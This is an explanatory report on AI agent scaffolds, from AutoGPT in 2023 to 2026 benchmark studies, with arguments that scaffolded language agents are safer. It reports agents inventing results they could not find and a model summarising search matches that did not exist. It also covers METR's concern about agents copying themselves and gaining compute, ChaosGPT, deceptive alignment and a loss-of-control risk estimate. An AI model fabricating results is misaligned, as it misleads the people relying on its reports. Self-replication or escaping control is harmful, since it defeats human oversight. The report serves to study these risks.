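The first reasoning models were cheap to train. DeepSeek reported that turning V3's base model into R1 cost $294,000, or 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5.5% of the cost of V3's pre-training. That figure excludes the cost of finding the method.

In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much of the gains came from reinforcement learning itself and how much from longer reasoning. In an early comparison, reinforcement learning had raised scores somewhat even with the length of the reasoning held fixed. But it had also allowed the model to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which contributed much more. The longer reasoning made each answer cost 30 times as much, while training cost perhaps 1% more than before. Epoch AI estimated that each source contributed about half of the gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two sources aren't fully separate,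 because a model benefits from long reasoning only after training has taught it to use the extra length.

Ord also compared the slopes of OpenAI's two graphs for o1. A hundredfold increase in thinking raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At those rates, ten times more reinforcement learning improves the score only about as much as three times more thinking. The comparison is rough because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, though a later graph for o3 fitted the same pattern.

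A poor return hardly matters while the outlay is small. If reinforcement learning costs a fraction f of pre-training, increasing it tenfold multiplies the total training bill by

(1 + 10f) / (1 + f)

Total training compute rises by 9% at f = 0.01 and 5.5-fold at f = 1, which is roughly the value xAI gave for Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord concluded that the period when scaling up this training could bring gains for little extra compute was nearly over. His conclusion assumes that the methods don't change.

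Models also take longer to answer. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview about OpenAI's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hosts said thinking time had grown a thousandfold in about a year, from a tenth of a minute to around 100 minutes.

Longer thinking also slows research. Latent Space quotes Brown as saying that when models replied at once, it was easy to run an experiment, look at the result and try again. Parascandolo could test "think step by step" on GPT-3 in an afternoon, but testing an equally simple idea once on a model that thinks for three weeks would take at least three weeks.

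## AutoGPT and the autonomous agents of 2023

Reasoning models are trained to work on a question for a long time. A short program can also keep an ordinary model working on a task for hours, by carrying out the actions it proposes and calling it again with the results. On 30 March 2023, sixteen days after GPT-4 came out, Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer in Scotland, published such a program, called Auto-GPT (now usually written AutoGPT). Users were meant to give it a goal and leave it to work on its own.

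### How the loop works

Grootendorst, in *Decoding Auto-GPT*, follows the program through a request for a vegan chocolate recipe:

1. The user enters the goal. GPT-4 turns it into a role, here "RecipeGPT", with five more specific goals.
2. The program builds a prompt from these goals, some rules, a list of available commands and a summary of what the agent has done so far. In the first round the summary is just "I was created".
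3. GPT-4 replies in a fixed format with its thoughts, a plan, a criticism of its own reasoning and one command.
4. The program carries out the command. Here it searches the web for popular recipes and saves the text it finds to a file.
5. The program stores a record of the step in a database. Another model first converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
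6. The program looks up stored records and GPT-4 summarises them. The summary goes into the next prompt, and the cycle repeats from step 3.

AutoGPT is essentially ReAct, the 2022 method of alternating thoughts and actions, with goal-setting and long-term memory added. Users normally had to approve each action. According to *Auto-GPT*, the project's introductory page, they could switch to a "continuous mode" without approvals, at the risk that the program would run forever or do things they would not have allowed.

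Yohei Nakajima, a venture investor in Seattle, wrote a variant called BabyAGI at about the same time. *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications* describes how GPT-4 completes the first task on a list, proposes new tasks based on the result, and reorders the list. Kahn (2023) points out in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that the original version only wrote text about its tasks and took no actions. Other developers soon added the actions.

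### Where a task goes wrong

Short tasks could go well. LangChain's *AutoGPT*, a documentation page for a version of the program, includes the log of a request for a San Francisco weather report. The model searched for the current conditions, wrote a forecast to a file and signalled that the task was finished. Its output for the first step included a reminder to make sure the information was accurate and up to date, but it never checked, which did no visible harm in a three-step task.

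A longer task shows how an unchecked assumption can spoil everything after it. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, tested agents with the same basic loop as AutoGPT. They worked at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. One agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, had to make sure that a certain program would restart within five minutes if it ever stopped. It went about this as follows:

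1. It installed a scheduler and set a script to run every five minutes, which was a sensible start.
2. It needed to know where the program was. It guessed a location without looking, and guessed wrong.
3. It wrote the restart script around that guess. The computer accepted the file without an error message, so nothing revealed the mistake.
4. It decided to test the script by stopping the program. The first command it tried was not installed, so it wrote another, aimed at any process with "scaffolding" in its name.

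The program in this test stood in for the agent's own scaffold. If it had been the real scaffold, the agent would have shut itself down with a script that could not restart it. A single command at step 2 would have shown where the program was.

### The excitement of spring 2023

AutoGPT spread through GitHub, where programmers share code and star projects they like. It had more than 140,000 stars when Grootendorst wrote, around July 2023, and Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open software, later recorded 178,271. By mid-April, according to Kahn, people were posting videos of agents that looked for sales prospects, researched products and debugged software.

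Nakajima had originally set out to build a company run entirely by GPT-4. Richards wrote that AutoGPT could "save humanity from mass job loss" by giving everyone a team of agents, in a tweet quoted in ETCentric's *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents*. But the project's own page warned that the program might do badly in complex business settings, and asked anyone who found otherwise to share the results.

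Other people worried about the same prospect. One user gave a copy of AutoGPT, named "ChaosGPT", the goal of destroying humanity, and it looked up nuclear weapons and posted hostile tweets. Kahn warned of automated fraud, cyberattacks and misinformation. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that it was easy to imagine such agents becoming difficult to control, but thought the most immediate danger was a large bill from OpenAI. Nathan Benaich, an investor, said the important questions were which tasks the agents suited and how robust they would be.

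METR's researchers were worried about agents that could earn money, acquire computing power and copy themselves to new machines. They judged that the agents of 2023 were far from being able to do this. They would not rule it out for the next generation of models, and expected that further training could make even existing models much better agents.

### What the agents could do

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier et al., 2023) tested AutoGPT on 466 questions that are simple but tedious for people. One is how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. Level 1 questions usually take at most five steps, Level 2 between five and ten, and Level 3 may take any number.

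| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Time per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 11 seconds |
| AutoGPT, using GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 minutes |
| GPT-4 with tools that a person chose for each question | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 39 seconds |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 minutes |

Across all 466 questions, these percentages are about 22 right answers for AutoGPT and 20 for GPT-4 alone. Davidson and colleagues name AutoGPT as an example of a post-training enhancement, but it barely improved on GPT-4 in this test. The tools themselves were useful, since GPT-4 got about 68 answers right when a person chose which tools it used. Mialon and colleagues suggest that AutoGPT's prompts or settings may be partly to blame. They are unlikely to have been hostile to AutoGPT, since one of them worked on it.

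Other GPT-4 agents did no better on websites. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a system for managing an online store. They wrote 812 tasks, such as finding out when a customer last bought shampoo, and used software to check whether the agent had completed each one. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.4% of the tasks, and people completed 78.2%.

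Kinniment and colleagues gave four agents 12 tasks each. Of the 48 attempts, 9 succeeded. All four found a password in a set of files, and at least one made a phone call through an online service, listed the BBC's most-read articles and looked up a number on Wikipedia. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included creating a Bitcoin wallet and counting the dogs in a picture.

Some agents failed on easy tasks. Asked for the BBC's ten most-read articles, one agent listed the first articles on the page, and another took titles from the middle of it. Two agents found the number of valid votes cast in Austria's 2022 presidential election, but another did not scroll down far enough and decided to wait until the results were out.

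### Why they failed

Part of the explanation is the multiplication of errors that also limits written reasoning. An agent can do better than the simple formula, however, because it sees the results of its actions and has a chance to repair its mistakes. If each action is right with probability p, and the agent notices and repairs a fraction r of its mistakes, then its chance of completing n actions is

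(p + r(1 − p))ⁿ

For an agent, recovering from mistakes matters as much as avoiding them. An agent that gets 95% of its actions right and never repairs a mistake completes a 50-action task 8% of the time, since 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08. If it repairs four mistakes out of five, its effective reliability rises to 99% per action and it succeeds 61% of the time.

The agents of 2023 were poor at both. A rough calculation from the GAIA scores, assuming five steps for Level 1 and eight for Level 2, puts human reliability at about 99% per step at both levels, and AutoGPT's at 68% for Level 1 and 50% for Level 2. The 50% figure rests on a single right answer, and Level 2 steps may simply be harder, but one would also expect reliability to fall in an agent that builds on its own mistakes.

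Kinniment and colleagues often saw agents fail to recover from mistakes. Agents blamed invalid passwords when the fault was in their code, or invented a result when they could not find one. One agent ended up repeating the same actions in more than half of the tasks it did not finish. The team had set the models to always choose the most probable token so that runs would be easier to reproduce. This may have made the loops worse, because a nearly unchanged prompt then tends to produce the same command.

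Developers often blamed AutoGPT's repetition on its memory. GPT-4 could take in only a limited amount of text, so the program had to pick out a few records and compress them into a summary. A similarity search finds records that resemble the current step, but these may not include the one showing that the same idea already failed. Summaries can also drop details that matter later.

Poor retrieval can't be the whole explanation, though, because METR's agents kept their recent history directly in the prompt and some still got stuck in loops. They also lost information when they delegated work to a fresh copy of the model. The main agent often left out essentials such as account details, apparently treating the copy as if it could already see them.

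A more basic problem was that nobody had trained these models to act as agents. GPT-4 had learned to predict text and then to answer people in conversation, which teaches a model little about trying a command, reading the error message and trying something else. METR's standard prompt even included the false statement that the model "has been fine-tuned to use this scaffolding".

A comparison in the study supports this explanation. The team ran almost the same scaffold with an early version of GPT-4 and with the released version, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless. The released version completed a few more tasks, although this extra training was not aimed at agents. It could also read longer prompts, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

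### An idea that arrived before its models

AutoGPT is nearly the opposite case from chain-of-thought prompting. Few people took chain-of-thought seriously in 2020, although the models were ready for it, whereas a great many took up AutoGPT's agent loop in 2023 before it worked. Christiano makes this point about both AutoGPT and LangChain in his July 2023 essay *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, and adds that people had developed such tools several times independently.

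Without Richards, the public would probably have had something similar to AutoGPT within weeks. Christiano had sketched much the same design in 2015, WebGPT ran in a similar loop in 2021, and ReAct and LangChain followed in October 2022. METR's team built its first GPT-4 agent on a pre-release version that OpenAI shared, so it had the loop before Richards published. Nakajima put BabyAGI on GitHub three days after AutoGPT appeared.

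Anyone with access to GPT-4 could also try the loop cheaply, since a full day of developing AutoGPT cost about $20 in calls to OpenAI. But the loop did not meet the condition that a technique has to work on existing models. The older text-davinci-003 did even worse than GPT-4. When METR's team had it search a file for a phrase, the search returned nothing, and the model wrote a summary of matches that did not exist.

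Some of GPT-4's ability was still untapped for lack of better scaffolding ideas. *WebOperator* (2025) lists results from earlier work, including a later scaffold that completed 35.5% of WebArena's tasks with a model listed as GPT-4. That was more than twice the original score, but less than half the human score.

Writing the loop took comparatively little of the work of building an agent, and WebGPT suggests that lack of training was the larger problem. WebGPT worked with GPT-3, a much weaker model than GPT-4, after OpenAI had trained it to use a single tool on data that took people thousands of hours to produce.

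### The same loop with trained models

In today's agents, a model still proposes an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes into the next prompt. The biggest change is that developers now train models to use tools and to keep working over many steps, largely with reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a program can check.

Scores on the 2023 benchmarks have risen a great deal. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a general-purpose agent with Claude Opus 4 answered 64.8% of 165 GAIA questions correctly, at about $4 per question. The same agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2% at about 74 cents per question. GPT-4 with hand-picked tools had scored about 15% on the full set. The answers to a set of GAIA practice questions have been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. On WebArena, an agent using GPT-4o reached 53.0%.

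METR has since measured progress by the length of the tasks that agents can finish, as Becker (2025) explains in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*. METR first times experts who are new to each task. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of each model's success rate against the human time. A model's time horizon is the human time at which its curve passes 50%. The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and the model itself may take much more or less time to do them.

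Becker puts the horizon at about 4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, and 15 minutes for o1-preview, released six months later. Over the long run, the horizon doubled every six to seven months, and the trend continued through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR estimated that model's horizon at about 2 hours 40 minutes, roughly ten times that of o1-preview, which was released 14 months earlier. This increase was faster than the long-run trend.

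The multiplication of errors helps to explain such rapid growth. If every action has the same reliability p after repairs, the number of actions that an agent completes half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

This gives about 14 actions at 95%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Each tenfold cut in the error rate lets an agent manage tasks about ten times longer, even though the success rate on single actions seems to barely change. Training can produce such cuts. It made Gemma 4 far more consistent at the online shopping tasks that Oh and colleagues used, and an agent needs that kind of consistency at each step.

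A horizon at 50% success is a poor guide to work that has to be right. If the error rate is constant, tasks that an agent completes 95% of the time are only about a fourteenth as long as those it completes half the time. Becker suggests that developers may need 95% to 99% correctness before they can accept an AI's work without much checking. In METR's trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The programmers knew their code unusually well and used models that newer ones have since surpassed. METR tried to measure the effect of newer tools, but reported in February 2026 that selection effects and other measurement problems limited its estimates.

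## How much scaffolds add to stronger models, 2024 to 2026

The agent scaffolds of 2023 disappointed partly because nobody had trained the models in them to act as agents. In March 2024, METR compared the value of such training with that of better scaffolding. It ran several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, faulty servers, rough numerical estimates and some GAIA questions.

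In a simple scaffold that offered only a command line and Python, GPT-4's base model completed 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%. OpenAI's post-training therefore added about 26 percentage points (the scores are rounded), roughly the same gain as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

METR then rewrote the scaffold's prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step and trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings to pick one. Success rose 8 points to 38%. Each score had a margin of error of about 6 points, so the gain was not statistically significant. If the errors are independent, the data are consistent with a true gain of anywhere from zero to about 16 points.

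AutoGPT and a version of ReAct did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model, so extra machinery can easily do harm.

The test probably exaggerates the advantage of training somewhat. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, whose 5% could have been higher. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which limited what it could try.

Two months later, *SWE-agent* (2024), from Princeton, argued for designing the interface between a model and a computer more carefully. Programmers' tools suit people, who can skim a long file, but the same file fills a model's limited context with unnecessary text. An agent-computer interface replaces these tools with commands that suit a model. According to *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026), SWE-agent's interface made agents significantly better at navigating a software project,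 editing code and running tests.

More elicitation effort could greatly raise a model's score. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites an earlier result in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with a lot.

### Elaborate scaffolds against a plain loop

Anthropic and OpenAI have since put much more work into their own coding scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR tested whether these scaffolds let models finish longer tasks. It compared Claude Code with a plain ReAct loop, using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with a scaffold called Triframe, using GPT-5. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before each action, several propose actions, and several more rate those actions.

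METR resampled its results many times and counted how often each scaffold did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

The transcripts suggest one reason. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to its to-do list after the plan had turned out badly. Both products are mainly for working alongside a person, so a test with no user may underrate them.

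*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested which parts of a scaffold help by adding them one layer at a time. The main tasks came from past machine-learning competitions. The agent had one GPU and usually 24 hours to build a system. The researchers then recorded whether its entry would have won a medal against the human competitors. Most runs used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model.

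1. They began with a chat interface, where the model had to write a complete program from a description of the data and saw only the error message if it crashed. Then they gave it a coding environment, where it could inspect files, run code and debug. This was by far the largest effect they measured.
2. Next they added search. Four methods decided which earlier solution to work on: the latest, the best, a balance of promising and little-tried ones, or none, so that each attempt started afresh. No method was significantly better than another.
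3. They then removed the outer program and let one session run for the full 24 hours, with a short prompt to continue whenever it stopped. It won significantly more medals than any of the four search methods.
4. Finally they let the agent delegate work, or ran three agents in parallel.

These are the medal rates for the last step, on 14 competitions:

| Setup | Medals with the solution the agent chose | Medals if it had always chosen its best |
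|---|---|---|
| Single session | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| With delegation | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Three parallel agents | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Three parallel agents exchanging messages | 33.3% | 53.0% |

The agents that exchanged messages did much worse, largely because they picked poor solutions to submit. But all three shared one machine, so the experiment shows little about what parallel agents could do with three times the hardware. The margins of error are also about 7 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from delegation or parallel work.

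The single session also outperformed four published scaffolds. With GLM 5.2, it won medals in 62.5% of 30 competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of the four. Brilliantov and colleagues tuned their own scaffold and may have known it better than the others, though they fixed bugs in the others and tried different settings for them. They also cite a comparison of 35 releases of software-engineering scaffolds that found no significant improvement on SWE-bench when the model stayed the same.

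Search had looked far more valuable in 2023, when Davidson and colleagues estimated that the search method LATS improved performance by the same amount as using ten times more training compute. But LATS assumes that an agent can submit several answers and get feedback on each. METR left LATS out of the 2024 comparison because the tasks did not allow that.

### Larger differences on other tasks

Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of Level 2 GAIA questions correctly with the ReAct scaffold and 84% with one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. Starace ran five models on 139 questions from GAIA's first two levels, three times each, in these two scaffolds and a third, in which the model wrote a plan and a fresh copy carried it out.

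Those figures leave out attempts spoiled by a software fault in Anthropic's service. If those attempts are counted as failures, the gap between Opus's best and worst scaffold falls to 14 points. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a web browser in place of a search tool, so the comparison mixes the effects of the loop and the tools.

The two planning scaffolds shared the same tools, which makes them easier to compare. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% on Level 2 when a fresh copy carried out the plan and 75.2% with the actor and rater, though the margins of error overlap. But Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, scored only 22.6% on Level 1 when a fresh copy carried out the plan, clearly below its scores with the other two scaffolds.

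Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Excluding the faulty attempts, this held for the Claude models on Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively.

*Just a wrapper? How much do scaffolds matter* (2026), by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, is broader but less controlled. It uses results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many of them in both a general scaffold and one designed for the benchmark. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, the right scaffold could make the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. Prices for a fixed level of performance fall about tenfold a year, so this saving was equivalent to roughly two years of progress. The effects varied by model, and on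 GAIA the same change of scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

In their data, scaffolds also explained more of the variation in scores than models did, after controlling for the benchmark and the price of each run. But better models usually cost more, so controlling for price removes part of the difference between models. The ranking also depends on what is in the data. If the leaderboard included GPT-2, the choice of model would explain much more. Most of the scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, and their designers may have fitted them to it.

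A prompt can matter as much as the scaffold around it. In June 2026 researchers had an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 write instructions for a smaller model, which wrote poems to be scored by a hidden judge. The agent had a limited budget of poems it could have scored. A general prompt and a change to the scaffold together roughly doubled the final score at every budget. The prompt told the agent that near-perfect scores were possible and advised it to keep testing different ideas. Whenever the agent tried to submit its work, the scaffold started a fresh copy of the agent with the old files and a summary.

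Just telling the agent to keep working did much less. In 13 of 15 such runs, it eventually wrote that it had nothing left to try, with more than half the budget unused on average. With GPT-5.5, telling the agent that high scores were possible was enough alone to triple the score. The agent had no way of knowing this, and in ordinary work there may be nobody who knows it, so the gain is probably an upper limit on what encouragement can do.

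### The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3

The widest published gaps come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. An agent sees a grid of coloured squares and must work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, uses a minimal scaffold so that every company's models face the same conditions.

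OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result to the scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game from scratch each time. It also deleted the oldest part of the record of play once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old history, used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

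ARC Prize now reports results both ways. Its adapted setup lets a model use the memory features that its developer built for it. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for the other two models from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
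| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra's best run also cost less in the adapted setup, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 in the standard one. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup and 35.2% in the standard one. Keeping private reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, and how the setup handles the game's history probably matters too.

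A better model raised the score on the standard setup by 55 points, from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra in September. The better setup added 37 points, less than the model did, so the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far. The two gains are easy to confuse because ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column without naming the setups.

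A more elaborate scaffold had already raised the older model's score much further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, up from 13.3% in the minimal scaffold. However, if a game scored below 80, they reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Scaffold designers can also study the public games beforehand.

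### What the gain depends on

These results conflict less than they seem to, because their baselines differ. METR's ReAct loop and the single-session baseline used by Brilliantov and colleagues already gave the model a command line and a record of its work. The chat interface and the minimal ARC-AGI-3 scaffold lacked one or the other. Scaffolds produce large gains when they supply something the model needs and cannot get by itself, but a search procedure or a second opinion may only repeat what a strong model already does.

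Brilliantov and colleagues found signs of such repetition in the logs. In the single session, the model had no instructions on how to search, but it tried relatively rare techniques, reused its earlier code and, towards the end, concentrated on combining and tuning its best solutions. The published scaffolds impose a similar pattern on the model.

Starace's study fits this explanation if the planning scaffolds made up for something the models lacked. Starace had switched off every model's reasoning mode to save money. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may do some of what that mode would have done, so the gap could be smaller with reasoning on, but nobody has repeated the experiment that way.

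The length of the task also matters. Suppose a scaffold halves the share of actions that leave an unrepaired mistake, and that one such mistake ruins the task. These are the resulting success rates, without and with the scaffold:

| Unrepaired mistakes per action | 20 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, cut to 5% | 12% → 36% | about 0% → about 0% |
| 1%, cut to 0.5% | 82% → 90% | 13% → 37% |

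The scaffold helps the weaker model more on the short task, but only the stronger model on the long task, because the weaker one fails there with or without it. A scaffold's value therefore need not shrink as models improve, if people also give the models longer tasks. This may be why Starace found a small gap for Opus on Level 1 and a large one on Level 2, although two levels of one benchmark are weak evidence.

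Scaffolds that solve about the same number of tasks can use very different numbers of tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a 2026 conference paper by Vats and Golev, tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For either model, pass rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, and all but the largest difference could have been due to chance. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also failed in its own way, regardless of the model. One tended to get stuck in idle loops until time ran out, and another often reached its turn limit.

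A simpler scaffold isn't always cheaper. In the machine-learning competitions with GLM 5.2, the single session used about $12 of tokens per run, while AiScientist, one of the published scaffolds, used about $2. The single session sends its whole history to the model at every turn, while AiScientist keeps starting new, shorter sessions. Renting the graphics chip cost $24 to $85 per run, so the difference hardly mattered there, but it would matter in a product that doesn't need one. On GAIA, ReAct was the simplest scaffold and used the most tool calls, averaging 22 per Level 2 question, compared with about 6 when a fresh copy of the model followed a plan.

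### How training absorbs a scaffold

Developers can use a working scaffold to produce training data that makes part of the scaffold unnecessary. They record a model's runs in the scaffold and train on the successful ones. The next version then plans, checks its work or recovers from errors without being told to, so the instructions for doing these things add little. Step-by-step reasoning also began as a prompting technique and was later trained into models.

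Small teams can use the method too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that ran an open Qwen model inside the Codex scaffold. A recorder saved the exact tokens of each session for later training, and one selected entry in each contest used weights trained by reinforcement learning. The best entries scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. Frieder attributes these scores to many complementary choices, so it is unclear how much the training contributed.

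Brilliantov and colleagues think that training models as coding agents now provides the benefits that hand-built scaffolds used to provide. The final DeepSeek V4 models gained more from the coding environment than the preview versions had, which suggests that further training taught them to use it. With Gemma 4 31B, the weakest model in the main comparison, the single session lost its lead to MLEvolve, a scaffold with a built-in search procedure. MLEvolve had the higher average, though the margins on medals overlapped. These results support the explanation but don't prove it, because the models differ in more than their agent training.

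In July 2026, Zeng and colleagues needed a scaffold to make models write down each game's rules in a testable form. By September, according to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra was recording game mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, without being told to use one. When it had a sandbox for running code, it also wrote simulators and planners for individual games. Training on similar scaffolds could explain this change, but general improvement could explain it just as well.

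Training can teach a model habits such as planning and checking, but it cannot give the model a live connection to the web, a computer on which to run code, or a record of earlier sessions that are no longer in its context. In Li and Liu's terms, the part of a scaffold that elicits abilities is temporary, while the part that extends what the model can reach remains necessary. The necessary part may still change. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* calls agent-computer interfaces transitional because they adapt agents to software made for people, and it proposes redesigning the software so that machines can call it directly.

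Training can also make a model dependent on a particular setup. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, which helps explain why they did so badly when the ARC-AGI-3 scaffold discarded it. An old scaffold can hurt performance in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues found that some models did worse with SWE-agent than with the leaderboard's general scaffold.

They speculate that developers will increasingly train models and scaffolds together, and that people without access to the weights will be unable to match the result. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard. But METR found no advantage for Claude Code over a plain loop with Opus 4.5, so the pairing helped little or not at all on those tasks. Whether a scaffold depends on a particular model also matters for security. Claude Code's scaffold leaked by accident in March 2026, and such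 a leak helps users of other models only if the scaffold works well with those models.

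## The argument that scaffolded agents are a safer route to capability than scale

Developers can raise an agent's performance with a better scaffold or a better model. Paul Christiano argued in July 2023 that improving the scaffold is much safer. He made the argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, an essay that mainly defends publishing information about what models can do. He wrote the essay at the request of the evaluation team that later became METR, but spoke only for himself.

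### The premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People build language-model agents from parts that each do a task people understand.
2. The parts communicate in language that people can read.
3. The scaffold supplies some of the ability, so an agent reaches any given level of capability with a weaker model.
4. Weaker models are less likely to deceive their developers.
5. So at a fixed level of capability, a system is safer the more it relies on its scaffold and the less on a larger model.

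AutoGPT pursues a goal through a series of small steps, each of which a person with that goal would probably rate highly. Christiano thought that even the models of 2023 would avoid a step that people would find unacceptable. Nobody has to turn the goal into a score, so the agent has no score to raise by cheating (reward hacking). People can also read the text passed between steps and intervene at any step.

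The third premise is that a developer can use a scaffold's compute-equivalent gain to reduce training compute, so a gain of ten would let them use a model trained with a tenth as much.

The fourth premise reflects a worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because it has worked out that this serves some other aim. Christiano links the risk to the complexity of whatever developers optimise end to end, adjusting all of it at once to improve the final result. People design the interfaces in a scaffold themselves, so ability gained from the scaffold should add little to this risk.

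Christiano doubted that scaffolds alone would keep up with rival methods. In the comments on the essay, he proposed using chain of thought and decomposition (splitting a task among several calls to the model) to get better answers, and then training the model to produce such answers directly. The training could use reinforcement learning, provided it rewarded the process and not the outcome.

### Goals written in plain English

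The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reach a similar conclusion for different reasons in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). Their "language agent" is a language model with files of ordinary sentences that serve as its beliefs, desires and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents run on GPT-3.5. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking the others for their votes.

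They contrast such agents with systems that learn a goal from rewards. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead of stacking it. Another system learned to open chests in a place with many chests and few keys. When researchers moved it to a place with many keys and few chests, it collected keys for their own sake.

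A language agent's goal would be stated in English, and a model like GPT-4 can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it and recognize that spare keys are useless. The agent's plans are also written down, so people or a weaker model can check them for danger.

To show how much this might matter, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from a 2021 estimate by Carlsmith of the chance that advanced AI, once it exists, escapes human control with catastrophic results. They judge that language agents reduce two of the probabilities in it "very substantially" and a third "moderately", and try two readings of those words:

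| Step (each assumes the ones before) | Carlsmith | Cut to a tenth, or by half | Cut by half, or by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This ends in permanent loss of human control | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
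| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The revised figures depend partly on how safe language agents are, but mostly on how likely developers are to use them. If language agents carried no risk and every other kind of advanced AI kept Carlsmith's 10%, an overall risk of 0.05% would require 99.5% confidence that advanced AI will take the form of language agents. Even an overall risk of 1.9% would require 81% confidence.

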